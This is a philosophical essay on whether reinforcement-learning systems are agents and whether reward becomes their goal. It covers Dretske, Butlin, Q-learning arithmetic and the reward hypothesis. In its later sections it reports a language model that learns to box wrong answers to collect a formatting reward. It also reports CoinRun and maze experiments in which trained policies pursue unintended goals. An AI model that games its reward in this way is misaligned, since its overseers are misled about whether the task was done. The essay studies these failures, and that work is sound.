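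They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but that alone doesn't make agency a matter of taste. Velocity also depends on the frame, and it has a correct value in each one. If a train travels at 30 metres per second and a passenger walks forward at 1, she moves at 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Anyone can convert between the two values by adding or subtracting the train's speed.

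Once someone has specified a frame, there is a right answer about whether a system is an agent, just as there is about its velocity. Anyone who understands the lenient frame should reasonably accept that the thermostat qualifies in it. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) builds this relativity to a frame into a formal definition of an agent. The definition roughly requires that a system can keep itself going, stays recognisably the same thing for a while, and can affect what lies outside it, all relative to stated choices such as what counts as outside and how far ahead to look. The paper compares systems only under matching choices, and it rejects the idea that this relativity makes agency an arbitrary effect of the observer. It does not prove Abel and colleagues' general claim, because it assumes relativity from the start.

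No formula converts the lenient verdict into the strict one. The two frames use different meanings of "adaptation", much as two people might use different cutoffs for who counts as tall. If everyone agreed on a meaning, this part of the relativity would disappear. The example of the thermostat and its designers arguably doesn't involve relativity at all. A wheel weighs less than the car it belongs to, but that doesn't make weight depend on a frame, because the wheel and the car are different objects. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone. That seems right, but then much of their case rests on the conditions where people are choosing a standard.

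Some frame-dependence comes from a particular method and disappears when the method is changed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that Kenton and colleagues' procedure can find an agent in one version of a causal model and none in an essentially identical version, depending on whether the modeller labelled certain variables as "mechanisms". The paper offers a definition that doesn't use those labels.

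Abel and colleagues suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle for ranking the remaining frames, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. Attributing a goal to the thermostat adds little to our predictions, because the rule "on below 20 degrees" predicts the switch just as well. Attributing a goal to a strong chess program adds much more, because it lets us expect the program to beat a beginner even if we can't predict a single move.

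The ranking still depends on what someone wants to predict. The device alone is enough to predict tonight's heating, but predicting next year's model requires including the designers. Ranking by predictive power alone would also favour Jiang's boundary 0, where nothing is left to chance, even though DQN and the person watching it can't see the generator. So one has to specify the question and the available information before ranking frames, but then some frames do predict better than others, regardless of taste.

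### Whether a body draws its own line

Barandiaran and colleagues would object much earlier, because in their account an agent has to define its own boundary. An observer can group a table, a lamp and a computer together as "the workplace", but nothing in those objects makes them a unit. They think people usually call robots agents for similarly external reasons, namely that the parts are joined together and the whole does something a designer finds useful. In a cell, by contrast, each process depends on others and would run down without them, so which processes belong to the cell doesn't depend on an observer.

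Barandiaran and colleagues support this with a regress argument. If an agent's boundary depends on an observer, the observer must be an individual too, and if the observer's boundary depends on another observer, the explanation never ends. So something must draw its own boundary. But this doesn't show that every agent must do so. A living engineer could draw her own boundary and then DQN's, which would end the regress. To exclude DQN, Barandiaran and colleagues must also claim that a system whose boundary is drawn by something else can't be an agent.

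They say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, uses their conditions to argue that systems made up of people and machines can be autonomous agents. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also looks for an alternative to observer-based accounts, because their conclusions may vary with the level of agency the observer has in mind. It proposes that an agent has its own laws at a "coarse-grained" level of description, which leaves out fine detail. Abel and colleagues could ask who decides which details to leave out.

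Where the agent ends can also be unclear in a living body. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity and social habits could each form a self-sustaining network, and that these networks can overlap in the same material. A person's muscles are part of their metabolism but fall outside the agent as Sutton and Barto define it.

Brian Tomasik, in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), doubts that a sharp line separates an agent from its environment. He notes that it can be unclear which parts of an RL program are the agent, especially if a programmer wrote it as one long list of commands, and he thinks people are not sharply separate from their surroundings either. In both cases, he says, we draw conceptual boundaries around parts that are relatively connected and stable. But connection and stability come in degrees. By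 that measure, a cell's boundary is much better justified than DQN's, because a cell dies if it loses its membrane, whereas DQN plays exactly as before when a theorist moves the line between it and the game.

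## The learning rule: being shaped by consequences

Unlike moving the boundary between DQN and its game, training greatly changes how DQN plays. Over millions of steps, the results of DQN's joystick movements determine which movements it makes later. Some philosophers think that a history of this kind makes a system an agent. If they are right, RL produces real agents, not just systems that engineers call agents. The idea is older than DQN, and its best-known version comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who was thinking mainly about animals.

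### Dretske's bird

Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that thought comes to govern behaviour through learning. As Butlin sets out the theory, a type of output counts as action under three conditions:

1. The system has internal states of some type that correlate with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of that type when it is in those states.
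3. It learns this partly because the states correlate with the feature.

Suppose a bird pecks at all sorts of things, and red pellets taste good. Whenever a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. A connection gradually forms between that state and pecking, and the bird comes to eat red pellets selectively. If the state had occurred with gravel instead, pecking would have brought no reward and the connection would not have formed. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets and is willing to call it a belief that there is a red pellet ahead.

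The word "because" in the last condition matters most. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain it through Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. If a friend's garage door opens by itself on a warm day, the triggering cause is the heat, which bent a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit and starting a motor. The structuring cause explains why the thermostat controls a garage door at all. Perhaps the friend wired it that way to let the dog out in warm weather. Similarly, a neuroscientist could trace the path from the pellet to the bird's peck without mentioning what any brain state means. Meaning comes in only when we ask why this visual state leads to pecking and not to preening, a connection that learning set up, just as the friend connected the thermostat to the door.

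Lockery and Stich thought this account fitted what neurobiologists knew about conditioning, but they doubted that it captured human thought. This doubt is less of a problem for a theory of minimal agency, which doesn't require the bird to think as we do.

### AlexNet meets the conditions too

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. As AlexNet trains on labelled pictures, some pattern of activity in the network comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, training tends to preserve weights through which the pattern raises the probability of the label "panda". All three conditions hold, so by Dretske's account AlexNet performs an action each time it labels a panda.

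Dretske would not have welcomed this result. In 1993 he argued that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had mentioned learning in neural networks in his book five years earlier.

The counterexample works only if AlexNet is not an agent. A defender of Dretske could insist that labelling a panda is a very simple action, but then spam filters would also act, and few people want to say that. AlexNet's function is to classify images, but having a function isn't enough to make something an agent, since a heart has a function too and isn't one.

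Butlin also identifies what AlexNet lacks. Even if its outputs affected which picture came next, its training procedure couldn't exploit this, because each correction concerns only the current picture. AlexNet therefore can't learn to do one thing for the sake of another. He builds this into what he calls the "instrumental view", on which something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

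1. It produces at least some of its outputs selectively, in response to its inputs, because of a process that includes learning.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. In other words, information about which inputs follow which outputs influences the process, and the process has the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

An output has instrumental value when it is worth producing for what it makes possible later. An agent in Butlin's sense has learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to, so it isn't enough for a system to learn and also produce instrumental outputs. If a programmer gives a robot the most efficient route through a maze, the robot isn't an agent in this sense, because it hasn't learned anything, even though each turn brings the exit closer. AlexNet isn't one either, because although it has learned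 a lot, none of it concerns what its outputs lead to.

### How credit travels backwards

Butlin uses a small environment to illustrate how Q-learning meets these conditions, and numbers make the example easier to follow. A system starts in state $s_1$ and has two options. Action $a_3$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action $a_2$ gives no reward and leads to state $s_2$, where action $a_4$ gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

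Q-learning keeps a value estimate, $Q(s,a)$, for each action in each state. After every action it calculates the "temporal difference error", which is the gap between the old estimate and a new one that takes the latest step into account:

$$\delta = R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and the middle term is the discounted estimate for the best action in that state. The system then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new estimate, $Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and let every estimate start at 0.

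The first time the system takes $a_2$, it earns nothing and arrives in a state where the best estimate is also 0, so the error is 0 and nothing changes. It then takes $a_4$ and earns 10, so the error is 10 and $Q(s_2,a_4)$ rises to 5.

On the next pass, $a_2$ again brings no reward, but now it leads to a state with an estimate of 5. The error is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, so $Q(s_1,a_2)$ rises to 2.25. The estimate for $a_3$ can't rise above 1, because its reward is never higher than that. After two passes, the system rates $a_2$ above $a_3$, even though $a_2$ has never brought a reward. With further passes, $Q(s_2,a_4)$ approaches 10 and $Q(s_1,a_2)$ approaches 9.

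The system has to try $a_2$ at least once. If it began with $a_3$, the estimate for $a_3$ would rise to 0.5, and without exploration the system would never reach $s_2$.

If $\gamma$ is set to 0, the learner ignores rewards from later steps. The estimate for $a_2$ then stays at 0 however often exploration passes through $s_2$, and the system keeps choosing $a_3$ except when it explores. It still meets Dretske's conditions, since it learns to choose $a_3$ in $s_1$ because of what happens when it does. But it seems to fail Butlin's, because nothing it learns depends on which state its actions lead to. The value of $\gamma$ could therefore determine whether the finished system is an agent.

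### Agents and near misses

Other methods learn the same preference for $a_2$ in different ways. In Monte Carlo control, a system plays many complete episodes under a fixed policy and averages the total reward that followed each action. It then shifts its policy towards the actions with better averages and repeats the process. In the example, it would record a return of 9 after $a_2$ and 1 after $a_3$. It never represents the fact that $a_2$ leads to $s_2$. Butlin still counts it as an agent, because where $a_2$ leads affects the totals, and the totals change the policy.

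Most bandit learners fail his test, as the system in the example would if the example contained only $s_1$ and actions like $a_3$. A bandit learner may maximise its total reward, but no pull is worth making for its effect on the next one.

Butlin's verdict on planners is harder to accept. Suppose a programmer tells a system exactly where each action leads and how much reward it brings. The system calculates that $a_2$ is worth 9 and $a_3$ is worth 1, and takes $a_2$ on its first attempt. Of all these systems, this one most obviously does one thing for the sake of another. Butlin denies that it is an agent, because it has learned nothing and so has little autonomy. In his view, it would be an agent if it had learned the same facts by trial and error before making the same calculation. He has since argued that systems that learn and plan in this way can act for reasons. He also denies that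 language models are agents when they have learned only to predict text.

Butlin's view that a frozen policy is still an agent follows from defining actions before agents. He defines actions as outputs caused by a certain kind of process, and agents as things that perform actions. He argues that a theory of agency needs an account of action anyway, because not everything an agent does is an action. If the capacity to learn to act instrumentally were what made something an agent, an untrained DQN would be one before its first random move. On Butlin's approach, DQN's early random moves are not actions. DQN gradually becomes an agent as learning explains more of what it does, and it remains one after training stops because learning still explains its behavior.

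### From functions to goals

Butlin takes the idea that history can matter in this way from the philosophy of biology. On the selected-effects theory, a heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping it. Hearts also make a noise, but that isn't their function. A function sets a standard, so a heart that pumps badly is malfunctioning. A glacier can carve out a valley, but nothing would count as carving it badly.

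Philosophers have used the same idea to explain meaning. Teleological theories hold that what a mental representation is about depends at least partly on functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. In Dretske's account, for example, the bird's visual state represents red pellets once learning has given it the function of indicating them.

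Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a leak in a gas hose that lasts because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but it would be odd to say that the leak is there *in order to* poison people. Nicholas Shea responded by accepting only certain sources of function, chiefly natural selection and learning from feedback. Both build complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes. Butlin extends this to machine learning, where training keeps the combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that don't. AlexNet's panda pattern therefore has a function, and it malfunctions when it responds to a badger.

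Butlin thinks goals require more than this and belong to whole systems. The feedback in RL includes the next input as well as the reward. The system stores information about what follows what, and uses it to change itself in ways that generally lead to more reward. We can then say that DQN as a whole moves left in a certain position because such moves tend to lead to more points over the rest of the game. He says that explaining an output this way amounts to attributing a goal to the system. He intends this account of goals to match his account of agency, so that all agents, and only agents, have goals.

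This is a thin sense of "goal". Butlin says it doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. It also differs from the sense psychologists use when they contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit, so a creature that acts only from habit could have goals as he defines them. He leaves testing the account against biology for later work. The account would gain support if it classed most animals as agents but not most plants, organs and populations.

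### An identical copy

Suppose engineers record every screen a frozen DQN sees and every move it makes, and use supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves. Suppose no one could tell the two apart by watching them play. Butlin says that DQN is an agent and the copy is not.

He admits that the copy's moves have instrumental value in a sense, since this value explains why DQN made them. But that value affects the copy only through the recordings. The copy would have learned in the same way even if the recorded moves had been pointless, whereas DQN's learning algorithm is itself sensitive to what moves lead to.

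One could reasonably ask why the networks' history matters, since it makes no difference to what either will do next. Someone deciding whether to enter one of them in a tournament could ignore it. I think the best answer on Butlin's side is that the history affects what counts as a mistake.

 

Suppose DQN never learned to deal with a ball in the far corner and always loses it there. Losing the ball is an error for DQN because it was trained to score points, but the same movement is a success for the copy because it was trained to match DQN. This difference is real, although it concerns how we should evaluate the two networks and not how they will behave.

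Engineers can also copy DQN by duplicating the file that contains its weights. On Butlin's reasoning, the duplicate should be an agent because its weights come from DQN's training. But the supervised copy's behaviour also comes from DQN's training, through the recorded moves. Butlin can reply that duplicating the file preserves the results of the original learning process, whereas the supervised copy went through a new process of the wrong kind. That reply separates the two cases, but it makes agency depend on how information got from one machine to another, which seems strange.

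Philosophers usually discuss this problem through a more fanciful example, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule replica of Donald Davidson. This "swampman" would talk and behave just as Davidson did, but he would have no history of learning or evolution. Theories that ground meaning in history imply that his mental states are not about anything, or that he has no mental states at all except perhaps conscious experiences. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues in which this implication was the most important reason for not accepting such theories. Butlin accepts the implication and says that the swampman would not immediately be an agent. Presumably he would start to become one as he learned.

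One can discount intuitions about the swampman because nothing like him will ever exist, but those about the supervised copy are harder to discount, since engineers routinely train networks to imitate other systems.

Daniel Dennett accepts that history fixes functions, but he thinks there is no deeper fact about what a device's states mean, and he thinks the same of people. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a coin detector moved from an American drinks machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size and weight as a US quarter. If the Panamanian owner chose the detector because it accepts quarter-balboas, then accepting one is now correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the device has changed. This suggests that an arcade owner who installs the copy because it scores well gives it the function of scoring points. Butlin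 could agree about the function and still deny that the copy has a goal.

### Why learning, and not evolution or design?

Dennett also objected more directly to Dretske in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991). According to Butlin, Dennett's objection is that Dretske never makes clear why learning has to connect an internal state with behaviour, when evolution or a designer could make the same connection. A newly hatched turtle crawls towards the sea without having learned to, but it seems at least as good a candidate for agency as a bird pecking at pellets.

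One argument for requiring learning is that thermostats would otherwise count as agents, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin calls this argument simple but unsatisfying, because it shows that the requirement excludes the cases we want to exclude without explaining why learning should matter. He adds that agents may need some independence from the information that went into their initial design. He concedes that more needs to be said, but accepts Dretske's learning requirement for the sake of argument.

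He also seems less committed to learning than his definition, which requires it. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that having a goal takes a history of "learning or selection" of the right kind. Engineers sometimes train a game-playing network by making random changes to it and keeping the versions with the highest total scores. This resembles evolution more than learning, but the scores reflect where the network's moves lead, much as they do in Monte Carlo control. It would be odd to count a network trained by Monte Carlo control as an agent but not one trained by selection, or the reverse.

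*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, also questions the requirement. It distinguishes between a system gaining a new internal state and an existing state coming to represent something. A manufacturer could install a state that doesn't yet represent anything but is "destined" to do so once the machine is at work. If so, a machine would need some history before it had thoughts, but it wouldn't have to build its own wiring.

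In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) argues that agency requires learning because a system comes to own the mechanism behind its behaviour by learning it. An agent has to control what it does, and he thinks it can do so only if that mechanism is its own. He illustrates this with projective simulation, an RL model in which an input activates one node of a network and activity passes from node to node along probabilistic links until it reaches an output. Rewards strengthen the links that led to them. The model doesn't represent reasons or intentions, and Räz claims only a thin kind of agency for it.

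In Räz's first example, an attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves, and the model has to block the attacker by moving the same way. At first the model moves at random, but with training it blocks most attacks. Räz compares it with a hard-wired program that responds correctly from the start and a program that always moves at random. He says neither program is even a candidate for agency, because the designers determined everything the hard-wired one does and chance determines what the random one does. Only the trained model has probabilities of moving left or right that were set by neither the designers nor chance.

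After 250 rounds, the arrows swap meanings. One version of the trained model falls from over 90% success to under 10%, then recovers. The hard-wired program falls to zero and stays there. A slightly better hard-wired program could cope by switching its response whenever it went unrewarded, but Räz doesn't count this as the right kind of learning, because the designers anticipated the change and told the program what to do. This distinction is hard to maintain, because the improved program and the projective simulation model both follow a fixed rule for changing their responses based on reward. Räz acknowledges that designers also choose the model's learning rule, and suggests that models can gain more control as designers leave more of these choices to them.

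Räz and Butlin would disagree about the arrow game. The model's moves don't affect which arrow comes next, so it has nothing instrumental to learn and resembles a bandit learner. The two should agree about Räz's next example, a maze in which only reaching the goal earns a reward. The model marks each link it uses with a "glow" that fades over time, and when it reaches the goal, the links that still glow brightest get the most credit. The average number of moves it needs falls from several hundred to about 15, and the shortest route takes 14.

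Räz's account also makes agency depend on the environment. In another game, every arrow has a colour that the model has never seen. A basic model treats each arrow as new and always moves at random, so it never counts as acting. A version that can learn to ignore colour does act. Räz calls the basic model a "potential agent" because it could learn if the colours repeated.

### Practice

Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, also connect agency with learning, but they focus on practice. They call fragility an "object-centered disposition", because a glass is fragile whether or not anyone ever drops it. Playing the piano is an "agent-centered ability", which a person has only because of many earlier attempts that each produced feedback. A traditional chess program that follows fixed rules is like the glass, because it can lose to the same strategy repeatedly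 without adapting. RL systems develop their capacities through repeated attempts and feedback, so Kasirzadeh and McGeer credit them with something like agent-centered abilities.

But their description of practice creates a problem. They say that someone who practises *intentionally* attempts an approximation of the ability and then adjusts it. DQN's first attempts are random, so if practice requires intention, DQN hasn't practised. If it doesn't, practice is just change in response to feedback, and it is less clear why such change should show that the system is an agent.

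Kasirzadeh and McGeer also hold that human and animal abilities need continual upkeep, as a second language does. A frozen policy doesn't deteriorate without practice, and engineers can transfer it whole to another machine. In that respect it is more like the glass. They recognise such differences and conclude that RL systems have a third, "blended" kind of ability. They also accept that a physical replica of a skilled creature would have all of its abilities from the start, although they think this tells us little about how biological abilities work. A swampman replica of a pianist could therefore play the piano immediately, whereas on Butlin's view he wouldn't yet be acting at all.

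### "Agent" or "policy"

Some AI safety researchers would prefer to call a trained network a "policy" rather than an "agent". They want to know whether training produces networks that plan internally towards goals, and they think that calling every RL-trained network an agent assumes the answer. The word "agent" isn't evidence that RL produces such networks, because textbooks already used it in the 1990s, before anyone could have studied what RL does to large neural networks. There is some other evidence, but it is weak. For example, engineers choose RL for tasks that seem to call for agency, and animals appear to learn in a similar way. A researcher can suspect that RL encourages the pursuit of goals and still call a particular network a "policy" until someone has looked at how it works.

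This is a good objection to anyone who argues from the name, but Butlin instead defines agency and argues that RL systems have it. His definition doesn't require internal planning, since the system in the Q-learning example qualifies with a table of three numbers. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still call a network a policy when planning is what matters. It would be a mistake to conclude from his argument that RL agents must be planning something.

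The neutral word "policy" could also cause confusion. Some game-playing programs combine a trained network with a search through possible moves, and researchers already call the network alone the "policy network", so "policy" could mean either the network or the whole program.

### How different are the updates?

Looking at the training arithmetic also makes RL seem less special. Q-learning estimates what each action is worth, but many RL systems, including most RL-trained language models, use *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability it gives to action $a$ in state $s$. When a supervised learner receives a correct answer $y$, it changes its weights by

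$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s)$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change that raises the quantity after it fastest. The basic policy-gradient method tries an action $a_t$, waits to see the return $G_t$, and changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The reason for this formula is easiest to see with a single choice. If action $a$ yields reward $R(a)$, the expected reward is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)R(a)$. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, its gradient is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)$. This is the average of $R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)$ over the actions the network picks, so the system can estimate the gradient by trying actions and observing their rewards.

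The two updates differ in only two ways. The supervised learner raises the probability of an answer that someone supplied, whereas the policy-gradient learner adjusts the probability of an action it picked itself. The policy-gradient update is also multiplied by the return. In the earlier example, a run through $a_2$ has a return of 9, so its update in $s_1$ points in the same direction as a supervised update with the label "$a_2$" and is nine times as large. A run through $a_3$ gives the same update as the label "$a_3$".

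RL can even be done with supervised updates alone. Suppose a network plays many games, is trained by supervised learning to repeat its moves from only the games it won, and then repeats the process with new games. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with no discounting, each round amounts to a policy-gradient update, because the lost games would have been multiplied by 0 anyway. Each update on its own looks like imitation. But the network's own moves determine its next inputs, and the final result determines which moves it is trained to repeat, so the procedure as a whole is sensitive to instrumental value.

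*AI Agent Systems* (2026), an engineering survey, says RL is appealing because it "optimizes behavior rather than one-step prediction". That describes the whole procedure better than it describes the update formula. A policy-gradient learner on a bandit problem uses the RL formula but is not an agent by Butlin's standard. The network that imitates its own wins does meet that standard, although it uses the supervised formula. A copy trained only on DQN's winning games would be harder to classify, because someone has chosen its examples by their results but its own moves have never affected what it learned.

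## Reward: whether it is the system's goal

Sutton and Barto's textbook describes an RL agent's goal as maximising a numerical reward signal. For a system like DQN, this could mean any of three things:

1. The designers used reward to specify DQN's task.
2. Reward changed the network during training, so that moves that led to points became more likely.
3. The trained network aims at reward.

Designers use reward to set tasks, and reward changes networks, but whether a trained network aims at reward is a separate question, which engineers' language can obscure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, describes a model that earns some reward for a correct answer and some for putting its answer in a box. If the problems are too hard, the model learns to box wrong answers, so the formatting reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. The guide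 concludes that "the model optimizes the thing you measured, not the thing you meant". That fairly describes what training does, but it doesn't show that the model aims at reward, because a model that had only picked up a habit of boxing its answers would behave the same way.

### What a reward function can ask for

In 2004, Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis, a general form of the claim about designers. Under this hypothesis, we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives.

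Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If the goal is to follow one particular policy that involves no randomness or memory, the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a designer can give +1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. This also works for a program that always pushes left for no reason, so showing that a system's behaviour maximises some reward function is no evidence that the system has a goal.

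In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who can convey a task to a learner only through rewards. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of states and actions. The reward function has to be "Markov", meaning that each reward depends only on the current step, not on earlier ones. They prove that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no such reward function can express.

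In one of their examples, Alice wants Bob to always move in the same direction on a grid, though any of the four will do. Suppose that always moving left and always moving up are both optimal from every square. Then left and up are both best moves in every square, so a policy that goes left in some squares and up in others is also optimal, although it breaks Alice's rule. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) generalises this to any Markov reward function, which determines a set of best actions in each state and makes every policy that sticks to those actions optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward function can make choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

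Alice can solve the problem in the grid by including Bob's last move in the state and penalising changes of direction. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) discuss a similar case in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. A gambler receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. A gambler who dislikes variance enough should choose the opposite of the first result, which guarantees a total of 1 but requires remembering that result. In both cases a single-number reward is still enough once the state includes more of the past.

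Tasks that no Markov reward function can express aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov reward functions couldn't express some of the sets, and the proportion they couldn't express grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. A Markov reward function can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

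1. *Completeness.* Of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.
2. *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence.* Someone who prefers A to B still does so when there is a fixed chance of getting some third option instead of either.
4. *Continuity.* If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
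5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Adding the same step $t$ to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1.

The last condition produces the familiar discounted sum. If $u(h)$ is the value of a history $h$, and $t \cdot h$ is that history with the step $t$ in front, then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Without this condition, one could still define reward as the change in value at each step, but the reward might then depend on the entire history.

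Some of these conditions exclude goals that people might reasonably have. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* questions completeness because happiness and justice may be incomparable rather than equally good. The paper lists the reward hypothesis among its dogmas, but it asks researchers only to recognize what a reward function rules out and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

Independence rules out goals that limit an average. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average. Route A uses 10 units and earns 5, while route B uses 12 and earns 8. If every trip takes the same route, the company prefers A, because B breaks the limit. But if half the trips are short and use only 6 units, taking B on the other half brings the average to 9, so the company prefers B. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement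 Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a related argument about animals, whose drives often set a minimum to meet rather than a quantity to maximise. It accepts that having several drives isn't a problem in itself, because a fixed formula can combine them into one number.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards with expressions in a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences among policies that the whole reward function expresses. Different numbers can therefore express the same goal, as when every reward is doubled. A designer can also add rewards for progress without changing which policies are best, provided that the penalties for setbacks are roughly as large. If a runner rewards herself for each improvement on the previous day's time but has no penalty for getting slower, her best strategy is to slow down and improve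 over and over.

If doubling the rewards leaves the goal unchanged, "the system aims at reward" can't sensibly mean that it aims at particular numbers. More importantly, these results concern what Alice can ask for, and they would hold even if Bob had no goals.

### Turner's argument

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that training a system with reward doesn't by itself make the system seek reward. He calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward when it can have either the reward or the completed task, but not both.

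One of his examples is someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If none of those thoughts was about reward, no thought about reward gets stronger. Now suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's routines for spotting rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but its training so far hasn't strengthened any tendency to act for the sake of button presses.

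The policy-gradient formula supports this, because the return appears there only as a multiplier on the change to the weights. The training program needs the return, but the network that picks the actions doesn't have to receive or estimate it.

Turner argues that selection for reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a system earns reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, selection for reward is also selection for reaching red things. Evolution similarly selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it. Some RL algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume that the system keeps trying every action in every situation, which would soon destroy a real robot.

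*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) distinguishes two uses of "goal" in RL: maximising the return, and a particular accomplishment such as grasping a spoon. In those terms, Turner expects training to produce systems with goals of the second kind.

His essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, and its argument is weaker for other methods. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply from the pseudonymous writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. The clearest case is a system that contains a reward function and searches for the actions it predicts will score highest. Such a system aims at reward, or at least at its own version of it.

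DQN is harder to classify. It picks actions by their estimated future reward, so in one sense it acts on reward. But if engineers stop its training and then change the game so that hitting a brick loses points, DQN will keep hitting bricks, because its estimates reflect what led to reward in training. If it were still learning, the estimates would gradually adjust to the new scoring. *Two notions of a goal* separates target states, which a system acts to bring about, from success metrics, which guide how learning changes it. After training stops, only the target states still affect what the system does. Animals keep learning as they act, which may be why it seems more natural to say that an animal seeks reward.

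### Running past the coin

Researchers have tested what trained networks pursue by separating the rewarded object from things that used to accompany it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a test using CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the character still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the rewarded goal.

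A character that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps, the trained system got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline. The paper suggests the small difference may only reflect that the trained system was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

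Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the system to find them anywhere.

The same thing happened in other games. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. In another game, the system earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the ratio was reversed, the system went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

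The researchers also looked more closely at what the CoinRun system had learned. It consisted of a policy and a "critic", a value function that helps to train the policy. Although the designers had rewarded the system for reaching the coin, the critic gave its highest values near the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. When the researchers let the character pass through that wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases, away from the place the critic rated highest. This supports Turner's claim that reward can shape a system without becoming its goal.

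One could also doubt whether the CoinRun policy has a goal at all, since "keep going right" might be little more than a reflex. The maze experiments are stronger evidence of a goal, because reaching a particular object takes different moves in each unfamiliar maze. On Butlin's historical account, running past the coin is a mistake, since training preserved the policy's moves because they led to reward. If the policy is judged by its behaviour instead, it succeeds at a goal that nobody intended.

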